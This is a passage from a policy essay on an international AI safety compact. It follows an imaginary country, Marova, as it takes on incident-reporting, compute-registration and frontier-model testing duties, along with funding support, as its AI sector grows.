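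Refusing to help also has drawbacks. Dunya News cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. A government that gets nothing from a compact has no reason to report incidents to it, or to stop a developer from using its territory as a haven. On balance, the case for the first three rows of the table is strong. For the last row, the compact should not pay for frontier training, but it should let countries attempt it under the common rules.

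### One country's path

Marova is an imaginary country of 30 million people with an income of $2,500 per person. It has a few good universities but no large AI developer or data centre. For simplicity, the threshold for testing stays at 10^25 FLOP throughout this example.

Marova joins in year 1. It immediately names an official for other governments to contact about incidents. It gets three years to pass a law, set up a reporting system and learn to act against anyone who removes the safeguards from a powerful open model. It receives the basic package and a vote. Its universities use their 100 chips to adapt an open model for two local languages.

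At the start of year 2, a foreign company applies to build a 20,000-chip data centre in Marova and open it a year later. The cluster could complete a training run at the testing threshold in about 15 days. By the time the chips start running, Marova must have registered the cluster, made the operator identify its customers, and be able to halt a training run. It still has two years of grace for its general reporting system. An annual fee of 0.1% of the chips' price, about $620,000, pays for the inspectors.

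Marova also bargains for 2% of the cluster's time, worth about $7 million a year at market prices, or more than twice the value of the basic package. Malaysia's complaint about merely hosting data centres suggests that other governments would want similar terms. The company might agree if Marova has cheap power, though a country with nothing special to offer would get less.

In year 6, a Marovan company plans to train its own model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the earlier rental price, the run costs about $28 million, so a full $5 million testing programme would add 18%. The company notifies the government 90 days before it starts. Like any home state, Marova must now make the company secure its model, get it tested before staff use it widely, and report the results to other members. An institute from another country runs the tests because Marova doesn't have one. The fund pays half the testing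 cost for this first model but nothing towards training.

In year 7, the tests show that the model is unusually good at writing cyberattacks. The company now has the heaviest duties, the same as an American or Chinese company would. They apply at once, with no vote on Marova's status for it to wait for or delay.

| Step | New duties | Support | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Contact point, incident reports, action against people who remove safeguards | Basic package worth $3.25 million a year | Three years, except for the contact point |
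| Hosts a large cluster | Registration, customer checks, power to halt runs | Training for inspectors, plus a fee from the operator | Until the chips go live |
| Becomes home to a developer above the threshold | Security, testing and reporting of results | Foreign testers and half the cost of the first tests | 90 days before training |
| Tests find a dangerous ability | Full frontier duties for the developer, with Marova enforcing them | Technical advice | None |

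Marova keeps the basic package throughout because its people are still poor. Support should depend on income, and could end the way a country leaves the UN's list of least developed countries, with three years' notice after its second successful review. If the fund cut support as soon as a local company trained a large model, the government would have a reason to hide or discourage the company.

The 90 days before the big training run are the riskiest part. If no foreign institute sends testers, Marova's company could lose months to a delay that its American rivals don't face, which is the gatekeeping Dar warned about. The fund should therefore be required to supply testers by the end of that period. If it fails, the company should be allowed to start training but not to release the model, and the fund should pay for the delay.
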